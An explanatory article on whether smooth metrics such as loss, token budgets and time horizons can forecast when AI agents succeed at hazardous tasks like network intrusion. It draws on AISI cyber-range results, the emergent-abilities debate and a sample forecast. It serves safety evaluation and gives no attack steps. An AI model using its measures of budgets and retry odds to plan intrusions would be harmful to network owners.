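# Whether continuous surrogate metrics predict success on dangerous AI tasks

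## Smooth measures, pass-or-fail tasks and the dispute over sudden abilities

A surrogate metric is a quantity measured now to predict another that is rare, costly or not yet observable. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure to predict the risk of a stroke. AI researchers have several candidates, most of which improve smoothly as models grow. The best known is the probability that a model assigns to a correct answer. Researchers want to predict whether a model can carry out a hazardous task from start to finish without human help, such as breaking into a company's network, moving through it and copying out its data. An end-to-end task like this counts as done only if the attempt reaches its final goal. The success rate can stay at zero through several generations of models and then climb quickly, so past success rates give little warning of the climb.

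### Loss, success rates and time horizons

A language model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Suppose one model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.001 and a larger model gives it 0.01. Both models will rarely produce that answer, but the log-likelihood rises from −6.9 to −4.6.

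Developers train a model by adjusting it to raise the log-likelihood of a vast body of text. They usually report the same quantity with its sign reversed and averaged over tokens, under the name of loss or cross-entropy, so that lower is better. Loss falls with size in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this regularity. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, give the standard form as

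L = c·N^(−α) + L₀

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), c and α are positive constants, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly random. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in N would cut the removable part by about a fifth. Curves of this type have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Most people outside laboratories care about downstream tasks rather than loss. These are tasks of practical interest, such as repairing a program or answering an exam question. The natural measure for them is the success rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds under stated conditions. Three successes in ten attempts suggest a rate of 30%, though with a wide margin of error.

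Many of the tasks that worry safety researchers require an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that it can act, read the result and act again. Researchers often summarize what agents can do with a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept up to date by the non-profit evaluator METR, defines it by how long human experts need for a task. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that analysts estimate the horizon by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the time humans need.

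### How a gradual gain turns into a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The agent completes the task with probability p²⁰. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to show that success falls to a chosen rate s when the task is ln(s)/ln(p) steps long.

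| Reliability of each step | Success on the 20-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 steps |

An evaluator who gave the weakest of these agents 20 attempts would see no successes about four times in five, and would probably record a success rate of zero. Raising step accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 looks minor on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles success on the 20-step task and makes the feasible task five times as long. Gains on short tests can therefore shrink while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly, which is the illusion in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues. Their formula doesn't account for steps of unequal difficulty or recovery from mistakes, both of which matter for real agents.

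A cut-off can produce a jump, as multiplication can. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this formally, with a hidden score that grows steadily with scale, z = a·log(s) + b, and a test that reports 1 if z exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 even though z rises smoothly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete in training who jumps a little higher every week but goes from almost never clearing a one-metre hurdle to almost always clearing it within a short time. Multiple-choice tests have a similar cut-off, since the model's answer is whichever option it gives the highest probability. If a wrong option holds 30% of the probability, raising the correct one from 10% to 29% leaves the score at zero, but raising it to 31% gives full marks.

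### Emergent abilities and the charge of a mirage

The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which catalogued such jumps. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, as Google's LaMDA models did at 68 billion. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a starker case from earlier work, in which accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

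One episode in the catalogue shows how a flat curve can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was at fault, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without a major design change.

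Wei and colleagues had already considered that exact-match scoring might make a series of small gains look like a sudden one, because it gives credit only when the output matches the whole target. For six of their tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved among small models whose scores had not changed. But they still could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

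Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden abilities are mainly a result of how tasks are scored. Their model starts from a loss per token that falls as a power law in N. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), and the probability of getting all k tokens of an answer right is roughly pᵏ. This is the 20-step calculation with tokens in place of steps. If the researcher counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about k(1 − p), which is linear in p, so the jump disappears. Small test sets can also hide ability. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero.

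They checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the right answer, instead of accuracy, the curves became smooth. With more test problems, every model scored above chance even on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

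That is good evidence that the choice of metric can create a jump, and that it created many of the reported ones. Other parts of the demonstration are weaker. Berti and colleagues point out that a model which answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the right answer, 9724, but is wrong by 7,000. They also object that the curves from the larger test sets look smooth partly because they are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little room. Schaeffer and colleagues warned against reading their paper as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

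Hu and colleagues agreed that ordinary tests are too coarse to register small success rates, so they kept the pass-or-fail criterion and sampled each model's answers up to 100,000 times. But they rejected the use of smoother metrics as a solution. A smooth curve for another quantity neither explains nor predicts a sudden rise in exact success, which is what evaluators want to know about. For example, evaluators cannot convert a loss of 1.0 on a task into an accuracy figure without measuring how the two are related.

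Jason Wei argued similarly in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. He added that a smooth surrogate would be very significant if it let people predict the exact score from smaller models, but he regarded whether it could as an open question. The interesting test of a surrogate is therefore how well it forecasts, which a smooth plot drawn after the results are known does not show.

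### Three claims about smoothness

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three claims as one:

- Some quantity underneath the jump changes smoothly.
- Researchers can extrapolate that quantity to models that do not exist yet.
- The extrapolated value fixes when a particular whole task becomes feasible.

Each needs its own evidence, and evidence for one does little for the next.

Performance often improves smoothly when measured with continuous metrics, but there are exceptions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two large exam-style tests, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Under both metrics, performance still turned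 upward at a certain level of training loss. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from random variation between training runs. They trained hundreds of small models per size to add long numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums than those in training and one that had not. The results also split when they partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture with 10% exam questions. Some copies stayed near 0% on MMLU, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The split remained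 when they measured log-likelihood instead of accuracy. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, but a developer that trains one very large model cannot measure that share from a single run.

A metric can turn a sudden jump into a smooth curve and still predict the next model's performance poorly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the score also took the wrong options into account, as any multiple-choice score must, that share fell to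 40%. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation. This is a problem for the mirage argument, because a 2023 paper also led by Schaeffer had used the Brier score to make a jump disappear.

The claim about a particular whole task is the hardest to support. Small errors compound over many steps, even when the forecast for single steps is reliable. A forecaster who expects a per-step reliability of 0.95, give or take 0.02, has to allow for a success rate anywhere from 23% to 54% on the 20-step task. In general, a small percentage error in p becomes roughly n times as large over n steps. The calculation also assumes that the steps are known. Windows on Theory suggests that for many real tasks, people may not know how to break the work into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it.

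A vague prediction is often good enough for ordinary products, because a company can wait and test the finished model, but precautions against hazards have to be in place beforehand. According to a TechInformed article on the International AI Safety Report 2026, companies' safety frameworks increasingly rely on "if-then" commitments, under which a model that reaches a defined capability threshold triggers safeguards chosen in advance. Building those safeguards takes time, and knowing that loss will keep falling does not tell a company which model will reach the threshold. A score near zero does not show that a model is safe, because an attacker who faces no consequences for failure can keep trying. An agent with the 1% success rate in the table's first row would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

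The metric argument alone was therefore not enough to justify reassurance. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported that the 2023 paper's lead author suggested people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new capabilities in larger models. His results describe the shape of performance curves on arithmetic and benchmark questions, but they don't show when a model could carry out a cyber-attack.

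*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) says that a forecast of when an ability will emerge during training must include a time stated in advance, calibrated uncertainty, and a measure of how much notice it gives at a known false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate requires runs in which the ability never emerges. These are scarce, so the researchers created some by altering the data or the architecture to block the ability. Their method raised no false alarms in 18 such runs.

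## Defining the task, the budget and the success rate to be forecast

A forecast needs a definite event, even if it includes a date and an error margin. "The model can break into a company's network" is too vague. Suppose two teams test the same model on the same simulated network. One team allows a single attempt of two million tokens, and it fails. The other allows ten attempts of 50 million tokens each, and two succeed. The teams could agree on these results and still disagree about whether the model "can" break in. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase could take the model past a threshold in a risk assessment.

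### What a forecast has to fix

The question has no answer until the forecaster fixes six things:

- the task, and the rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded
- the success rate that counts as feasible
- the number of attempts
- the token budget, which is the most text an agent may process in one attempt
- the scaffold, which is the software that connects the model to its tools and manages the attempt
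- the help that the agent gets, whether from people or from the test itself

The success rule matters most for long tasks. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing multi-stage attacks), has 32 steps and ends with stealing data from a protected database. An average of 16 completed steps could mean that half the attempts completed all 32 and half completed none, or that every attempt stopped after 16. The rule must also specify which answer counts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers per attempt and credited the best. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of their tests.

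The success rate to be forecast depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish two measures for an agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is pᵏ. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, pass@k is 83% and pass^k is 0.2%. Pass@k is the measure to forecast for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but p is better if the first failure would alert the defenders. Both formulas assume independent attempts, so neither covers an attacker who saves progress from one attempt to the next.

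Scores are often published without the conditions under which they were measured. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget and 34 did not give the number of attempts per task. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, warns that a score without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Even a stated budget can be ambiguous, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and this repeated input may or may not count. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) includes it in the total, whereas some published limits cover only the text that the model writes.

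A test can itself give the model help that is easy to overlook. McFadyen and colleagues told models in one condition whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, further answers after the first added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Real attackers sometimes get such feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit worked. Starting conditions are another form of help. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the agents on its ranges begin with access to a network that nobody is defending. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) specifies that the models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled.

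The budget should be based on the attacker the forecast is about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a patient attacker can scout the target, wait for good conditions and learn from failures. A budget that looks large to an evaluator may also cost little money. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. If an attempt costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, each success costs $200 on average.

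### What AISI found when it raised the budget

Evaluators used to have a fair reason for small budgets: agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens helped little. AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether this was still true by running models from before and during November 2025 on their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models improved, but the newer ones made better use of the larger budgets. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

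AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, extends the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The researchers swept the token budget from low to high and measured how performance changed. This does not take a separate run at every level. McFadyen and colleagues, whose technical paper describes the method, ran each attempt up to a high limit and recorded κ, the number of tokens at which it first reached its final score s. The average score at a smaller budget t is then

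S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of attempts and the last term equals 1 if attempt i had reached its score within t tokens, and 0 otherwise. For the cyber tasks they used five attempts at each of 71 problems, with a limit of 50 million tokens. The method has a weakness, which METR (2026) points out. An agent that expects a small budget may work differently from one that expects a large one, so cutting a long run short is not quite the same as running a short one.

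About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks (self-contained problems rather than whole attacks) were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed as many as 50 million. The budget had a larger effect on time horizons. AISI estimated each model's 80% time horizon counting only successes within a given budget. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

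The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a horizon that doubles every five months under the small budget would double about every three months under the large one. AISI attributes the difference to newer models gaining more from additional tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the larger gains came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently from needing fewer tokens.

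The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the finding that horizons rise. When AISI described its cyber suite in May 2026, the longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Its later estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical technique that keeps a curve within bounds when nearly every attempt succeeds. The estimate therefore depends partly on the choice of technique.

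AISI reasonably keeps the small token limit for tracking progress, because it leaves some tasks unsolved and makes models comparable over time. But a forecaster who applies the trend measured under that limit to an attacker with 50 million tokens will underestimate both what the attacker can do now and how quickly that will improve.

### Why long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law,

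tokens needed ≈ a · Tᵇ

where T is the human time, a is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person 60 times as long therefore needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures climb faster than the fitted exponents allow, so they are only a loose guide. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend.

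A fixed budget B is enough for tasks up to a length of about (B/a)^(1/b). Agents can make a full attempt at shorter tasks but run out of tokens on longer ones, so the budget causes failures mainly on the longest tasks, which are also the most similar to a complete attack. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The power law also helps explain the steady rise in average scores. If the lengths of a test's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets agents fully attempt a similar number of additional tasks.

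If tokens were the only limit, the formula implies that raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, would make the longest feasible task about 20 to 70 times as long. AISI's frontier horizon became only about seven times as long, which suggests that agents also fail at long tasks for reasons that a bigger budget doesn't remove.

For the same reason, an agent that hits its token limit was not necessarily close to success. In the joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Raising its budget substantially made almost no difference. The slope of the score curve is more informative. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the last doubling of the budget:

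slope at the limit = [S(limit) − S(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they regard anything below 1 as weak growth. All ten models they compared on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even the scores at that budget are lower bounds.

Evaluators who measure this slope have to hold the tasks constant. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that token use can also rise because models are completing larger tasks.

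### Where a larger budget adds little

HealthBench, a medical test that scores answers against criteria written by doctors, is the clear exception in AISI's results. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, the models had no tools and little to check an answer against. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the automated grader may also have held scores down.

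Even there, how the tokens were divided mattered. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. The ten shorter attempts raised the chance of getting at least one answer above the median score from 50% to 78%, but a user would have to recognise the best answer to benefit.

The effect of a larger budget also varies within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success unevenly on Cybench and brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. A forecaster therefore needs data on how success changes with budget for tasks similar to the one being forecast.

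The gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on two software-engineering tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started from the largest budgets commonly used for the same tests, 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, and found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points.

### One task and an average over many

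AISI words its horizon result carefully. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's testing setup, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. This estimate describes a group of tasks, so a particular attack may be much easier or harder than its length suggests.

Consider a test with two tasks, a harmless password puzzle and the theft of a customer database.

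| | Puzzle | Database theft | Average | At least one theft in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 50% | 92% |

The two models have the same average, but Model B is far more dangerous. Applying the pass@k formula to that average would give 97% for both models, which is wrong for each. METR suggests that an overall pass rate is probably adequate if all tasks are equally valuable, or if every agent finds the same tasks hard. Neither is a safe assumption here, because the theft matters much more than the puzzle, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

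Budget curves are also smooth partly because they average over many tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks how agents improve with time on many tasks, found that the curves for single tasks were often jagged and that averaging over more tasks made the curve smoother. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that successes on a given task tend to fall within a narrow range of budgets on a logarithmic scale. The chance of solving that task therefore follows an S-shaped curve, even though the average over all tasks rises in a nearly straight line. They could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, but found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

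More attempts at the same tasks do not make up for having too few tasks. For M tasks with N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

(τ² + q/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p). Extra attempts shrink only the second term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which is far too confident. A forecast about one named task needs repeated attempts at that task, because a high average elsewhere cannot settle it.

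### A complete forecast statement

Take an invented range called Halden Freight, and suppose that the forecaster is worried about an attacker who can afford five attempts. A success rate of 20% would give that attacker about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. Fifty test attempts would cost around $500 at the average price that AISI reported in March 2026. But a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would reach ten successes in 50 only about 56% of the time, so the statement should specify the observed count:

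> By 30 June 2027, at least one publicly available AI model will succeed in 10 or more of its first 50 attempts at Halden Freight, a simulated company network of 30 computers. An attempt succeeds only if the agent copies the whole customer database to a server outside the network. The agent starts each attempt in a fresh copy of the network, with an ordinary employee's password and no memory of earlier attempts. Each attempt ends after 50 million tokens, counting output, reasoning and all input, even when repeated. The agent uses a published scaffold with a command line, standard attack tools and automatic summaries of its work so far. The testers disable the model's cyber safeguards, give no hints or feedback, and do not defend the network. The forecaster puts the probability at 40%.

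## Forecasting success from log-likelihood

The forecaster may have to estimate the 40% probability in the Halden Freight statement when every existing model scores zero on the range. Anyone with full access to those models can still measure their loss, and a developer can extrapolate loss to a model it has not yet trained. The most established forecasting method converts this extrapolated loss into a success rate. Nearly all the evidence about the method comes from exam questions, arithmetic problems and short programs, which are much simpler than breaking into a network.

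### Extrapolate the loss, then convert it

The developer first trains a ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share one recipe, and measures the loss of each. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, write the first curve as

L(C) = γ + α·C^(−β)

This is the earlier scaling law with γ for the irremovable part of the loss and training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), in place of model size. The second curve turns loss into accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried both a straight line and an S-shaped logistic curve. With the signs arranged so that k is positive, the logistic version is

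accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score a model can reach, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the climb is.

In a hypothetical test with four options per question, the loss on the correct answers follows 0.4 + 2·(C/10²⁰)^(−0.15), and accuracy follows the logistic curve with b = 0.25, a = 0.7, k = 5 and L₀ = 1.2.

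| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.40 | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 1.82 | 28% |
| 10²² | 1.40 | 44% |
| 10²³ | 1.11 | 68% |

The loss falls steadily, so a developer whose ladder stops at 10²¹ FLOPs can extrapolate it to larger models. But the accuracy of the small models provides very little information about L₀. If L₀ were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the model at 10²¹ would score 27% instead of 28%, a difference that most tests could not detect, but the model at 10²³ would score 59% instead of 68%. An error of 0.05 in the extrapolated loss would change that 68% to 63% or 72%. A forecaster has to allow for errors in both L₀ and the extrapolated loss.

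The developer has to choose which loss to extrapolate for the first curve. General loss, measured on a large sample of ordinary text, is easy to obtain and falls predictably, but most of that text is unrelated to the task. The loss on the test's own correct answers is more directly related to the task, but Xu and colleagues consider it harder to predict, because questions differ in difficulty and small models may make no progress on the hard ones. The choice hardly mattered on the benchmarks that Krajewski and colleagues used, where log-probability, loss and the Brier score each explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy.

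The developer has to choose which models to use when fitting the second curve. The ladder's models share the same training data, but they may all perform at chance. Models from other developers can fill in the upper part of the curve, but the developer then has to assume that a given loss means the same thing for a model trained on different data.

Averaging causes a less obvious error. The first curve predicts the average loss over a set of questions, but accuracy depends on the average probability of a correct answer, which can differ between sets with the same average loss. If two questions each have a loss of 2.05, the chance of a correct answer is 13% for each. If one has a loss of 0.1 and the other 4.0, the average loss is the same but the average chance is 46%. Xu and colleagues therefore sort questions into groups of similar difficulty before fitting anything.

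### GPT-4, Llama 3 and the model ladders

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 in 2023 is the best-known early success. As Krajewski and colleagues describe it, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from about 1,000 times less compute. The forecast skipped the loss altogether and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate:

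−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

OpenAI's forecast covered only part of HumanEval, and Xu and colleagues point out that the method did not predict the full set. Zero has no logarithm, so a problem that the small models never solve cannot enter the average. This restriction is tolerable for a developer checking whether training is on course, but it is serious for a safety forecast because the hazardous tasks are usually the ones that no small model can do. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

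Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3 in 2024. It related training compute to the loss on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, then used an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into accuracy. In the same year, Bhagia and colleagues developed a version that needed less compute, using a ladder of models from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used it to predict the scores of two much larger models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. On MMLU, the exam-style test, the predictions were off by 1.3% and 0.7%. On four other tasks the average error was 6.9 percentage points, and these were often tasks with unstable scores. Training fewer ladder models tended to make the predictions worse.

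The ladder method was designed for multiple-choice tests, where the loss on the correct option is an obvious surrogate. Krajewski and colleagues say it is unclear which surrogate to use when the test is whether a program runs correctly.

### Whether equal loss means equal ability

The second step assumes that two models with the same loss are equally good at the task, however they reached that loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* supports this. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model (a checkpoint) about every 43 billion tokens and ran the checkpoints on 12 English and Chinese tests. When they plotted score against loss, the three models fell on the same curve. Another 28 models, trained from scratch with different amounts of data, mostly did too.

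On eight of the tests, scores rose as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school-level maths test GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. A forecaster who knew that threshold could predict which future model would be the first to improve. But Du and colleagues found it by training models that crossed it. For a task that no model can do yet, the same graph would be flat, and a forecaster couldn't tell from it at what loss scores would start to rise. Forecasters also can't apply the figure of 2.2 to another company's models, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how the model divides text into tokens. Du and colleagues kept the training text, the tokens and the architecture fixed.

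Xu and colleagues found that models with equal loss can get different scores. On an exam-style test, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones with the same training loss. They suggest that a small model needs more training steps to reach a given loss, and may learn more general skills in the process. On GSM8K, models whose learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) declined along a cosine curve did worse than models with a constant rate, again at equal loss. These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues if loss determines ability only approximately. An approximate relationship is enough to show a trend across a wide range of models, but not to forecast a score within a few points.

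The text used to measure loss also affects the forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two collections that consist largely of web text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a described scene continues, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training data looked better.

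In a later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on the link between loss and ability only when the training data stay fixed. They also found that the first step can fail if developers don't tune their small models carefully. They estimated a scaling law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Careful tuning matters less for larger models, because the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

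All of this favours forecasters inside a company, who know the training data and can rerun the small models and measure loss on any text. A government evaluator comparing models from two companies usually has none of these advantages.

### How a correct answer can gain probability and lose

Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the correct answers would not settle the accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in their 2024 paper by following the calculation that turns a model's log-likelihood into a score:

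1. The evaluator starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, considered among all the texts that the model could have produced. For a single question, this usually rises steadily with training compute.
2. Taking the exponential gives the probability of the correct answer. The order of the models does not change, so rank correlations with compute stay the same.
3. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options gives the correct option's share. The wrong options now affect the result.
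4. The question scores 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

Step 3 weakens the correlation with compute the most, and it causes the sharp drop on hard science questions described earlier. Step 4 weakens the correlation further. Across many combinations of benchmark, model family and statistical summary, the correlation weakened in the expected order in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of correlation.

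Suppose that a smaller and a larger model answer the same question, and that A is correct.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Probability of B | 0.008 | 0.045 |
| Probability of C | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Probability of D | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Log-likelihood of A | −4.6 | −3.5 |
| A's share among the options | 42% | 33% |
| Answer chosen | A | B |
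| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model assigns the correct answer three times as much probability as the smaller model does, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of B rose even more. If many questions follow this pattern, accuracy falls while the log-likelihood of the correct answers improves. The Brier score, which is continuous, also gets worse here, from 0.49 to 0.71 (lower is better), because it uses the same shares.

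This pattern is plausible in real models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute grows, perhaps partly because better models can identify the kind of answer required. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because these shifts don't cancel out as random errors do. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only on questions where one of them was competing with the correct answer. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they do not know whether such trends would extrapolate.

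### How well the forecasts have done

Lourie and colleagues looked in their 2025 paper at how often accuracy follows loss regularly enough to extrapolate. They reviewed 46 tasks on which other researchers had tested models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and checked whether scores followed the formula

y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the score and x the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did so. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or climbed suddenly.

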